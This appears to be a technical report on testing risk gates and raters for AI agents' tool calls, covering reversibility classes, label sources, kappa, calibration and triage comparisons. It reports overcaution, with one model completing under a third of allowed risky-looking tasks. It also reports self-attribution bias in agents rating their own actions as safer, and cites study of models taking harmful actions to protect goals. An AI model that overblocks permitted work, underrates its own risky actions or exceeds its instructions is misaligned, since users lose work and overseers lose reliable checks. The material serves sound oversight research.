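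Scope is easy to overlook because two tools can have the same result. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, give the example of changing one employee's manager. Three of the available tools go through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. The other three bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the database or using master credentials for every company directory. Parkinson and colleagues class the first three as "write" tools with a cost of 3 or 4 out of 10, and the others as "administer" tools with a cost of 8 or 9. The more powerful tools can do much more damage if the agent makes a mistake.

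Unlike the other four properties, authorization is not a feature of the action itself. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates it from apparent risk with four versions of each task, including one that looks risky but is allowed and one that looks routine but is forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 percent of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7 percent of the risky-looking allowed ones. A test with a single "risk" label per task could have shown the high blocking rate without showing that the model failed to complete most of the allowed tasks that looked risky.

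### Reversibility classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi's scale covers only reversibility. They applied it to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The examples in this table come from their registry.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing the changes prepared for a project's next version | Act |
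| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Saving a new version in git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes prepared for the next version | Ask every time |
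| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take the effect back or make up for it | Changing rows in a database | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without a person's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed version. A log of every edit meets the first condition, but that isn't enough if the agent lacks permission to reverse the edits or a customer has already read them.

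The class can depend on a call's arguments, such as the file name or the text of a database query. Each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect, and specific rules can lower the class for narrower uses. If no rule matches, the tool keeps its starting class. A file editor in preview mode, for example, changes nothing and can drop to R0. Waghmare and Sufi want such rules to describe a safe form exactly, because the absence of a dangerous word doesn't show that a call is safe. A query that begins with SELECT, the database command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

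A tool missing from the registry gets R4 unless its developer has supplied trustworthy information about it. This rule deliberately over-triages so that a dangerous tool isn't treated as safe merely because nobody has classified it. A company can lower a class for its own systems if it documents the reason. For instance, it can treat a file edit as R1 if its software confirms a backup before each edit, but a backup can't lower the class of a disclosure.

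Li and colleagues, by contrast, assign one risk level to each tool, regardless of the call. A file-deletion tool has the same level whether the agent is about to delete a scratch file or a customer archive. This suits their system, which chooses tools before the agent has written any calls. But it is too coarse for a gate, which has to assess each call separately.

MCP lets developers attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool is read-only, can destroy data, or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes and compared the results with the classes in their registry. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 got a different class, which was higher than the registry's for 85 tools and lower for 33. Thirteen of the mismatches were unavoidable because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

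Some of these differences would change which tools a gate stops. If the gate asks a person about any tool rated R2 or higher, then with the hints instead of the registry's labels it would let through 20 tools it would otherwise stop, and stop 41 it would otherwise let through. Ten tools had a read-only hint but an R4 label in the registry. Neither source is necessarily right, since the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

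Reversibility also doesn't measure how much harm an action would do. A harmless typo in a public post is R4, while an expensive purchase with a cancellation fee could be R2. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one that needs compensation loses points for what the compensation can't recover, and one with irreversible or external effects scores 0. They note that the score measures neither overall safety nor authorization. A gate built on reversibility therefore needs another way to judge how much harm an action would do and whether the user wanted it.

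### Where reference labels come from

Once the levels are written, someone has to label a set of test actions so that raters can be scored against those labels. The labels can come from experts, written rules or what happened after each action.

In *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System* (Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh, 2020), two emergency doctors, who were also the study's investigators, read each patient's complete record, including test results and the final diagnosis, and agreed on a level. Experts can weigh details that no rule covers. However, a level reached by discussion doesn't show how often they disagreed at first, and knowing the diagnosis can make an early warning sign look more obvious than it was.

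Rules give the same answer every time and can label millions of cases, as in Sax and colleagues' study of emergency visits, but a mistake in a rule affects every case it covers. Tests of rules can also easily be circular. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier gave the expected class in all 738 of their checks, but the expected classes came from the same rules. The result shows that the software follows the rules, and Waghmare and Sufi say that it doesn't validate the rules themselves.

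Checking a rule against outcomes, such as the deaths and intensive care admissions in Wandl and colleagues' review, can show that the rule is bad. To check a reversibility rating, a tester can perform the action and then try to undo it. The registry rates saving a version in git as R1 because a standard command reverses it. But when Waghmare and Sufi tried this halfway through a merge, which combines two lines of work, the files came back but git lost its record of the unfinished merge. In another trial, a colleague saved a later version before the undo, and the same command removed the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's.

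They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a rich-text editor. The correct class for closing a tab therefore depends on the browser and the type of text field, which only an experiment of this kind would reveal.

For other kinds of risk, outcomes depend partly on luck. Deleting forty shared branches without asking is dangerous even if nobody turns out to need them, but raters who looked only at the outcome would label it harmless. Outcomes are also missing for actions that a gate stopped, and some harms, such as those from a leaked password, may appear months later. Outcomes are therefore best for checking factual claims such as "this command can be undone". Raters still have to judge whether an action was too risky to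 take without asking.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two careful people apply the same definitions and get different labels, at least one label is wrong or the definitions are unclear. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of identical labels, but some matches happen by chance. Kappa subtracts them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 actions. Each calls 30 of them dangerous, and they agree on 20 of those. They also agree that 60 actions are harmless, so their observed agreement is 80 percent. If each rater picked 30 actions at random, they would both say "dangerous" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time and both say "harmless" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent, and kappa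 is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works for any number of raters.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-level scale, however, confusing levels 1 and 5 is far worse than confusing 3 and 4. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

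weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared. The choice can change the result considerably, as Lim and colleagues' data on the ESI show. Junior paramedics in a Malaysian hospital rated 262 patients, and senior paramedics rated them again from the written notes:

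| | Junior: 1 | Junior: 2 | Junior: 3 | Junior: 4 | Junior: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior: 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior: 2 | 0 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior: 3 | 0 | 4 | 83 | 18 | 0 |
| Senior: 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 80 | 7 |
| Senior: 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

They agreed on 217 of the 262 patients, or 82.8 percent. Chance agreement is 31.1 percent, so unweighted kappa is 0.75. All 45 disagreements were by one level, so the average linear penalty is 45/262, or 0.17. The average expected by chance is 0.96, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.17/0.96 = 0.82. Quadratic weights give 0.89. Lim and colleagues describe their 0.75 as a weighted kappa, but it matches the unweighted kappa. A reader who compared it with another study's quadratic weighted kappa would underestimate these paramedics' agreement.

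Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements. In 33 of the 45 disagreements, the junior paramedic chose the less urgent level. If the senior was right, those were under-triages and the other 12 were over-triages. Swapping the table's rows and columns would not change kappa, so anyone building labels for a gate should publish the whole table.

### Why rare dangers lower kappa

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 1,000 actions dangerous, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 99 percent of all actions, but chance alone would produce 98 percent agreement because both raters call nearly every action harmless. Kappa is therefore only 0.49. This low value is justified, because each rater confirms only half of the actions that the other considers dangerous.

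The same raters can also get very different kappas on different sets of actions. Suppose each catches 90 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 77% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 0.13 |

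The raters are as good in the last row as in the first. But when only 1 percent of actions are dangerous, most of what each rater flags is a false alarm, and they rarely raise the same false alarm. Out of 1,000 actions, each would flag about 59, and they would have only about 11 in common. Real agent logs are probably closer to the last row, but test sets often include many dangerous cases. A kappa of 0.72 from such a test set doesn't mean that labels for everyday actions will be equally consistent.

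### How well triage staff agree

Emergency medicine is a rough guide to how much agreement to expect from trained people using a detailed scale. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis of several triage scales for children, found a pooled weighted kappa of 0.747 between nurses and 0.782 between physicians.

Studies of the ESI found similar figures. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses from four Swiss hospitals rated the same 30 written cases and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Agreement within each hospital ranged from 0.78 to 0.84, so colleagues may share local habits. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between nurses and physicians. It also cites an early study in Boston in which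 77 percent of ratings matched exactly and another 22 percent were one level apart.

The level of agreement reported also depends on the type of kappa used. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, the same ratings by senior and junior nurses had a simple kappa of 0.63 and a weighted kappa of 0.77.

Agreement may be lower with live patients. Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013), in *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*, had two nurses assess 146 patients at the same time, without seeing each other's ratings, and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60. The nurses used a Danish scale and got no training for the study, which could also explain the lower figure. But agreement could be higher on written cases because raters all get the same information and don't have to choose what to look at or ask. Similarly, people who label an agent's actions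 from a short summary may agree more than people who inspect the files themselves, because they all see the same selected details.

### How well raters agree about agent actions

The figures for agents range more widely, partly because the studies measured different things:

| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Five attributes of 80 tools | A model and human annotators | Kappa 0.95 overall |
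| Parkinson and colleagues | Read, write or administer, for 150 tools | Labels drafted by a model, and one independent person | 82% exact, kappa 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues | Five risk levels, for 150 tools | Labels based on three models' ratings, and one person | 60% exact, quadratic weighted kappa 0.36 |
| Yang and colleagues | Risk of the tool calls in a run, from 0 to 3 | Human annotators | 91.5% exact, no kappa |

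Ji and colleagues' overall kappa of 0.95 probably overstates agreement. Their attributes include what a tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. The separate kappas average 0.89 and range from 1.00 for what the tool acts on to 0.77 for sensitivity, which is the more relevant figure for risk. The overall figure is probably higher because it pools labels that nobody could confuse, such as "read" and "high sensitivity", which lowers chance agreement and so raises kappa.

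In Li and colleagues' study, the models agreed with each other more than the labels agreed with a human expert's. The three models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 on the tool collection with standardized descriptions and 0.52 on the one with vaguer descriptions. When the expert labeled a random sample from both collections without seeing the existing labels, the weighted kappa was only 0.36. Models can share assumptions that people don't, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a label is right.

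The 91.5 percent agreement in Yang and colleagues' study is hard to interpret without a kappa. As a simplified example, suppose the annotators could only choose safe or risky. If both called 80 percent of the runs safe, 91.5 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.73, but if both called 95 percent safe, it would be only about 0.1. Agreement within one level on the four-level scale was 91.7 percent, barely above exact agreement, so when annotators disagreed, they were nearly always at least two levels apart. They evidently had different ideas of what had happened or what counted as risky, and finer definitions of neighboring levels wouldn't fix that.

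When people disagreed with labels from models, they tended to see more risk. In 20 of the 27 disagreements in Parkinson and colleagues' study, the label was "write" and the human rater chose "administer". Li and colleagues' expert was more cautious than the model about tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data. Ji and colleagues' annotators rated a tool that opens web pages, which can lead to phishing sites, as moderately sensitive, while the model rated it low. This evidence comes from few raters, and they may have been too cautious. But if they were right, labels drafted by models rate some tools as less risky than they are, and an agent that makes the same mistakes will still get a good score.

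Waghmare and Sufi report that a reviewer's ratings matched their registry for 75 of 148 tools (50.7 percent). The only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor, who approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because it didn't account for a search tool's ability to write its results to a file. No second person rated the tools independently, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between raters or the registry's accuracy, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that it does. The pattern of mismatches is still useful for revising the definitions. Sufi's rating was higher than the registry's for 67 tools and lower for only 6, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

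### Why authorization is harder to label

Two raters can look up whether a tool can write to a database in the same documentation, and the answer is the same for every call. Documentation can't settle whether the user authorized a particular write, which depends on what the user said, meant and agreed to earlier, and on who owns the data. Raters have to fill any gaps themselves. One person reads "clean up old branches" as permission to delete anything stale, while another assumes that it covers only the user's own laptop.

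Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeJudge* that five professional penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 when judging whether an agent's tool calls stayed within the scope of a request. As one would expect, this is lower than any of Ji and colleagues' figures for fixed attributes. But the studies used different categories and mixes of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder authorization is to judge.

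Clearer instructions can raise agreement. Yang and colleagues wrote facts about permission into their tasks, such as who had approved an action and where its output could go. Pairs of annotators then agreed 99.5 percent of the time on whether each version of a task was safe. However, the annotators could see version names such as "Hard-Benign" and "Covert-Malicious", which gave away the intended answers. Real requests also rarely state their limits so fully.

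A labeling guide can replace some of the missing facts with a convention, for example that permission to delete covers shared branches only if the user mentions them. Raters would then agree more often about the branch deletion. But the convention is a policy choice, and an agent that sensibly interprets the request differently would get a lower score.

### The labels limit what a test can show

A rater's score is its agreement with the reference labels, so no test can show that a rater is more accurate than the labels. When a rater disagrees with a label, the test counts the disagreement as the rater's error, even if the label is wrong.

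When dangerous actions are rare, a few wrong labels are enough to distort a rater's measured miss rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are truly dangerous. The labelers recognize 8 of them, overlook 2, and mark 8 harmless actions as dangerous, so 99 percent of their labels are correct. A perfect rater would flag all 10 dangerous actions, but only 8 of the 16 that the labelers marked, so its measured miss rate would be 50 percent. A rater that made all the same mistakes as the labelers would have a measured miss rate of zero, although it would really miss 2 of the 10 dangerous actions.

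High agreement between labelers doesn't show that the labels are correct, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely when a model drafts the labels and a similar model is tested against them. The best remedy is to have new experts re-examine the actions on which the rater and the labels disagree, without telling them which answer came from the rater. They should also check a sample of the actions on which the two agree, because mistakes shared by the rater and the labels appear only there.

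## Testing whether a model's risk estimates are calibrated

Many gates need only a risk level, such as "high", but the formula for deciding whether to stop an action needs the probability that the action is dangerous. Most models will give a number if asked, though it can be poorly calibrated or discriminate poorly. A rater is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10 percent does harm. Discrimination is how well a rater scores dangerous actions above harmless ones, whatever scale it uses.

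### Ten actions and two raters

Suppose two raters estimate the probability that each of ten actions will do harm, and someone later records what happened.

| Action | Harm? | Rater A | Rater A × 4 | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete forty shared branches | Yes | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Pay a supplier's new bank account | Yes | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| Restart the live web server | No | 12% | 48% | 30% |
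| Email the customer list to a partner | Yes | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Add a column to a database table | No | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Install a software package | No | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Edit a settings file | No | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| Rename a folder | No | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Run the tests | No | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Read a file | No | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 7.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
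| AUROC | | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Rater A ranks the actions well. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and A ranks 20 correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.95. Its one mistake is scoring the server restart above the customer email. But A's probabilities are far too low, averaging 7.5 percent when 30 percent of the actions did harm.

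The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower scores are better. Rater A gave the branch deletion a 20 percent chance of harm, and it did cause harm, so A's squared error is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Rater B gives every action 30 percent, whether it is deleting branches or reading a file, yet its Brier score is slightly better than A's. The score combines calibration with discrimination, so a tester should also report AUROC, which measures discrimination alone.

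Multiplying A's estimates by four corrects their average without changing their ranking. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should stop any action with an estimated risk above 25 percent. With A's original estimates, it would let all ten actions through, but with the corrected ones it would stop four, including all three that did harm. With B's estimates, it would stop all ten. B gave every action the same estimate, so no formula applied to those estimates can separate the harmful actions from the harmless ones, and doing so would require better information or a better model.

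Testers should fit a correction on different actions from the ones they use to test it. Correcting estimates by multiplication can produce probabilities above 100 percent, so a common alternative is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities. *NEXUS* (2026) applied Platt scaling to a small statistical model that scores the risk of agents' plans. This reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of about 6.5 on a benchmark of 428 synthetic cases. That error is the average gap between stated and actual rates after grouping similar estimates.

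An agent can become better calibrated almost entirely by learning its base rate of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small agent in a text-based game to estimate its own chance of success, with rewards for accuracy. Its average confidence fell from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, much closer to the actual success rate of 5.7 percent. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

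### Agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models how likely an agent was to complete a coding task. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests.

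Some estimates came before the attempt, based on the task description and the existing code. Others came a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. After the attempt, the estimating agent reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of this review, it was instructed to look for bugs first.

| Model (actual success rate) | Before | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
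|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%, AUROC 0.62 | 73%, AUROC 0.58 | 61%, AUROC 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%, AUROC 0.53 | 77%, AUROC 0.51 | 62%, AUROC 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%, AUROC 0.64 | 61%, AUROC 0.55 | 47%, AUROC 0.64 |

Every average estimate in the table is well above the actual success rate. In the ordinary review, Gemini's average estimate was 77 percent for an agent that succeeded 22 percent of the time. With a sample of 100 tasks, the 22 percent could be off by about 8 points, far too little to explain the gap. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of those for successful tasks were below 30 percent.

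All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than in the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, which involved a browser's dark mode, the first estimate was a 45 percent chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed.

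Drops in Claude's confidence during the attempt were no more useful. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent at the first checkpoint to 17 percent at the last, which was below its actual success rate. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An operator who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

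Prompting models to look for bugs made their estimates less overconfident, but it didn't help GPT separate good patches from bad. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates still do little to separate good patches from bad, and they must be close to 35 percent for most tasks, much like rater B's.

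The bug-finding prompt lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The prompt may have helped the models find real faults, but these differences could also be due to chance. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave the same fix 25 percent because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

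Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. For 87 percent of tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the agent would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Failing at a task and doing harm

Kaddour and colleagues measured confidence in success, not risk of harm. An agent can write a patch that doesn't work without harming anything, and it can do harm by deleting exactly the branches it meant to delete. The gap between 77 and 22 percent therefore can't be converted into a miss rate for dangerous actions. The base rates also differ, since most of the coding attempts failed but few of an agent's actions do harm. A model that gives every unlikely harm a 5 percent chance would overstate the risk fiftyfold if the real rate were 0.1 percent.

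The finding is most relevant to honest mistakes, such as an agent being too sure who owns a branch, and much less relevant to cases where an agent knows a deletion exceeds its instructions.

The methods carry over more fully. A tester can ask for a risk estimate before and after the agent writes a command, to see whether a plausible command lowers the estimate. If a new prompt makes an agent more cautious, the tester can check whether its ratings rose more for dangerous actions than for harmless ones. Models were also overconfident about patches by other models, so any extra bias toward their own work would need to be tested separately.

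### Asking models directly about harm

When models estimate other kinds of risk, they often rank cases well but give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found in tests on 31 datasets. Relevant data may reduce this miscalibration. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models saw the results of other AI agents, then predicted how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. A model rating the risk of commands might likewise give better probabilities if it knew how often similar commands had caused damage, except when a command was unfamiliar.

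The size and direction of the error can depend on which company made the model. *StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 models' ratings of how harmful stereotypes are with people's ratings. Google's Gemini and Gemma models gave lower ratings than people for nearly every kind of attribute, while several OpenAI models were close to the human ratings or slightly above. The families differed mainly in how lenient they were overall. Recalibration can correct this difference, but a threshold tuned for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

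A model can also catch most harmful cases by flagging too much. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the severity of harm in 100 counseling dialogues, and two experts judged whether each dialogue was harmful. The model caught 91.5 to 95.2 percent of the dialogues the experts called harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together with the reported agreement rates, these figures imply that the model also flagged roughly half or more of the dialogues the experts considered harmless.

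Consistent answers aren't evidence of accuracy. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) asked models which of two harms was worse, and a single severity scale reproduced the direction of 98 percent of their choices. A model could be this consistent and still rank the harms in the wrong order. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored small open models on how they communicate likelihood in words. One model, R1 7B, scored 0.96 for consistency but 0.18 for calibration.

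### Which way models err when they triage patients

Emergency medicine allows a larger test because hospitals have already labeled the cases. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The records contained each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs staff recorded at triage. Physicians trained in the Emergency Severity Index had rated every patient on arrival, and their ratings served as the reference.

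All seven models over-triaged on average, by between 0.15 and 0.74 of a level. The best, DeepSeek, reached a weighted kappa of 0.47, well below the 0.70 or higher common among triage staff. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average error because its errors in the two directions largely canceled out, but it also had the lowest kappa, 0.18. Although it rated urgency slightly too high on average, it greatly underestimated the need for a hospital bed, recognizing fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted.

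A model that mostly overestimates risk on one dataset may mostly underestimate it on another. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on two sets of hospital records. On Korean records, which experts had labeled afterwards, it rated 35.2 percent of patients too high and 12.8 percent too low. On American records, which used the triage nurses' own ratings, it rated 11.4 percent too high and 31.8 percent too low. The nurses' errors may partly explain the reversal, but the patients and the triage scales also differed.

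Models also seem to underuse the most urgent level, even when they over-triage other patients. Lee and colleagues saw this in the American records, and *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found it in all five models it tested. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, put 78 percent of true level 1 patients at level 2. An agent with the same tendency would fail to stop for some of its riskiest actions if only the top level triggered a stop.

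Examples helped GPT-4o more than instructions to reason step by step, which slightly increased under-triage. When Lee and colleagues showed it 40 similar past patients with their triage levels, under-triage on the American records fell from 31.8 to 14.3 percent and overall accuracy rose from 57 to 68 percent, but over-triage rose from 11.4 to 18.4 percent. For agents, the equivalent would be to show the rater similar commands that people have already labeled.

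Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested discrimination, but not calibration, by asking GPT-5-mini which of two children was more urgent. It was right for 73 percent of 114,052 pairs. Accuracy was 96 percent when one child was at triage level 1 and the other at level 5, but only 61 percent for levels 1 and 2. The model also tended to rate younger children as more urgent. It was right 89 percent of the time when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, but only 52 percent when the adolescent was more urgent. A test that asks agents to compare easy pairs, such as wiping a disk and reading a file, could likewise hide poor judgement about harder ones.

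### How the question changes the rating

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to 16 variants of four written cases, covering only asthma and a complication of diabetes. The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no errors in 128 responses about strokes and other classic emergencies.

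Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the study's 60 basic cases through six other models. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergencies | Accuracy in all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% | 82% |
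| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% | 84% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% | 79% |

Under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first row and the last, although overall accuracy barely changed. In the patient-style version, every free-text answer counted as under-triage was only one level too low. A typical answer about diabetes told the patient to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high or they couldn't check. Two judge models had to convert this advice into a single letter, and they often chose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". In an earlier experiment by the same group, free text had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in only 4 of 25 trials on an asthma case, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers.

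An agent's best answer can also be conditional. For example, it might answer that deleting the branches is safe if their contents are already in the main code. A scale of low, medium and high forces the agent to drop that condition. A gate that received the condition could check whether it holds before allowing the deletion.

Small changes in the wording or layout of a description can also affect a model's risk estimates. In the ChatGPT Health study, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 percent of borderline cases when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 percent when they did not. Most of these shifts were toward less urgent care. The study found no such effect in clear-cut cases. A user's phrase such as "just a quick cleanup" might influence an agent's borderline ratings in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that separating the same patient facts with commas instead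 of line breaks raised a combined accuracy score from 0.50 to 0.57.

A scale with more levels lets a rater express finer differences but also creates more chances to be one level off. In the *EQUITRIAGE* study, all five models came within one level for more than 82 percent of patients, but the best at matching the exact level, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for 44 percent. Merging neighboring levels would raise the exact-match rate even if the models' judgement didn't improve.

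*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses separate seven-point scales for the likelihood and severity of harm to a user, which distinguishes an unlikely disaster from a likely nuisance. But labels such as "Moderate" don't correspond to probabilities, so a tester can't tell whether a likelihood rating of 4 is too low without counting how often actions rated 4 do harm.

### How many dangerous cases a test needs

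A calibration curve plots stated probabilities against how often the predicted events happened. With few cases, the curve can look bad even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated medical model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the curves showed actual risks anywhere from 0 to about 30 percent.

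The usual rule of thumb is at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without to estimate AUROC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) likewise recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues treat such numbers as a starting point, because the right sample size also depends on the model and the spread of its estimates.

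Several of the tests above were much too small to give precise estimates. Kaddour and colleagues had between 22 and 35 successes per model, enough to show a large average error but not the exact shape of a calibration curve. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models each recognized all twelve of the most urgent cases, but a model that misses 22 percent of such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of recognizing all twelve.

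If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, a random sample needs about 200,000 labeled actions to include 200 dangerous ones. Testers can save work by including extra dangerous actions, but must then correct for the altered mix. Suppose they start with 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and keep all the dangerous ones and a random 1,000 of the rest. A calibrated rater's estimates would look far too low, because half of the test set is dangerous instead of 1 percent. Counting each harmless action 99 times restores the original mix. AUROC needs no such correction, because it compares dangerous actions with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each.

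Very low probabilities are the hardest to check. In the branch example, the gate should require confirmation whenever the risk is above about 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the actions it lets through are harmful, testers would need a sample of about 3,000 of those actions, none of them harmful.

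## Testing the agent on actions it has just produced

Most tests of risk ratings use cases that someone else prepared, such as patient records or another agent's patches. In real use, an agent that rates its own action has just written it, and its input includes the conversation in which it did so. Khullar and colleagues published the main experiment on the effect of this difference in March 2026. They found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears on their own side of the conversation, a tendency they call self-attribution bias.

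### One action in three formats

Suppose an agent has written the command that deletes forty shared branches, and a tester wants it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The tester can ask for the rating in the same reply as the command, in a later turn, or in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues use the fresh conversation as the baseline. The bias is the difference between a rating in the agent's own conversation and the baseline rating. Both ratings are of the same action, so its quality or style can't explain a difference.

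Khullar and colleagues also varied who wrote the action, so some of their tests were on-policy and others off-policy. They used four main settings:

| Setting | The task | What the model rates | Who wrote the action |
|---|---|---|---|
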